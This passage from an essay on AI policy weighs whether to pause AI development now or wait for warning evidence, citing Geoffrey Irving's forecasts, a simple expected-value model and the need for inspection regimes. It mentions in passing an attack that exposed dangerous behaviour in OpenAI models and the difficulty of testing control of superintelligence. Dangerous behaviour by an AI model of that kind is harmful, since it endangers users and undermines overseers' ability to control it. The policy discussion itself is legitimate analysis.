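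Evidence may also arrive too late to use. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, argues in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that the most basic disputes about AI safety will stay open until it is too late to change course, so developers should pause now. In an August interview, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he said he expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%, though he does not claim precision. He also thinks that fewer than ten people, including the heads of the leading companies and of a few countries, could slow AI down if they agreed to.

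Irving's argument weakens the case for waiting. In the earlier example, waiting gave the forecaster at 50% an expected gain of 4, but only because a clear warning was certain to come in time. If the chance of such a warning is q, the expected gain from waiting is 4q, and acting now is better once q falls below a half. The forecaster at 20% still loses by acting now, however late the warning comes. To persuade him, Irving would also have to show that AGI is closer than he thinks or that the loss is much larger than 20, as it would be if everyone died.

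Some evidence comes early. METR measured an acceleration at Anthropic before anyone had fully automated AI research, and the Hugging Face attack exposed dangerous behaviour in models that OpenAI could still shut down. Evidence about whether people can control a superintelligence is much harder to get early, because researchers can test their methods only on weaker systems. A government that wants the option of a pause also needs inspectors, agreements with other countries and ways to detect large training runs. These take time to set up, so it would have to start on them before it thought a pause was necessary.
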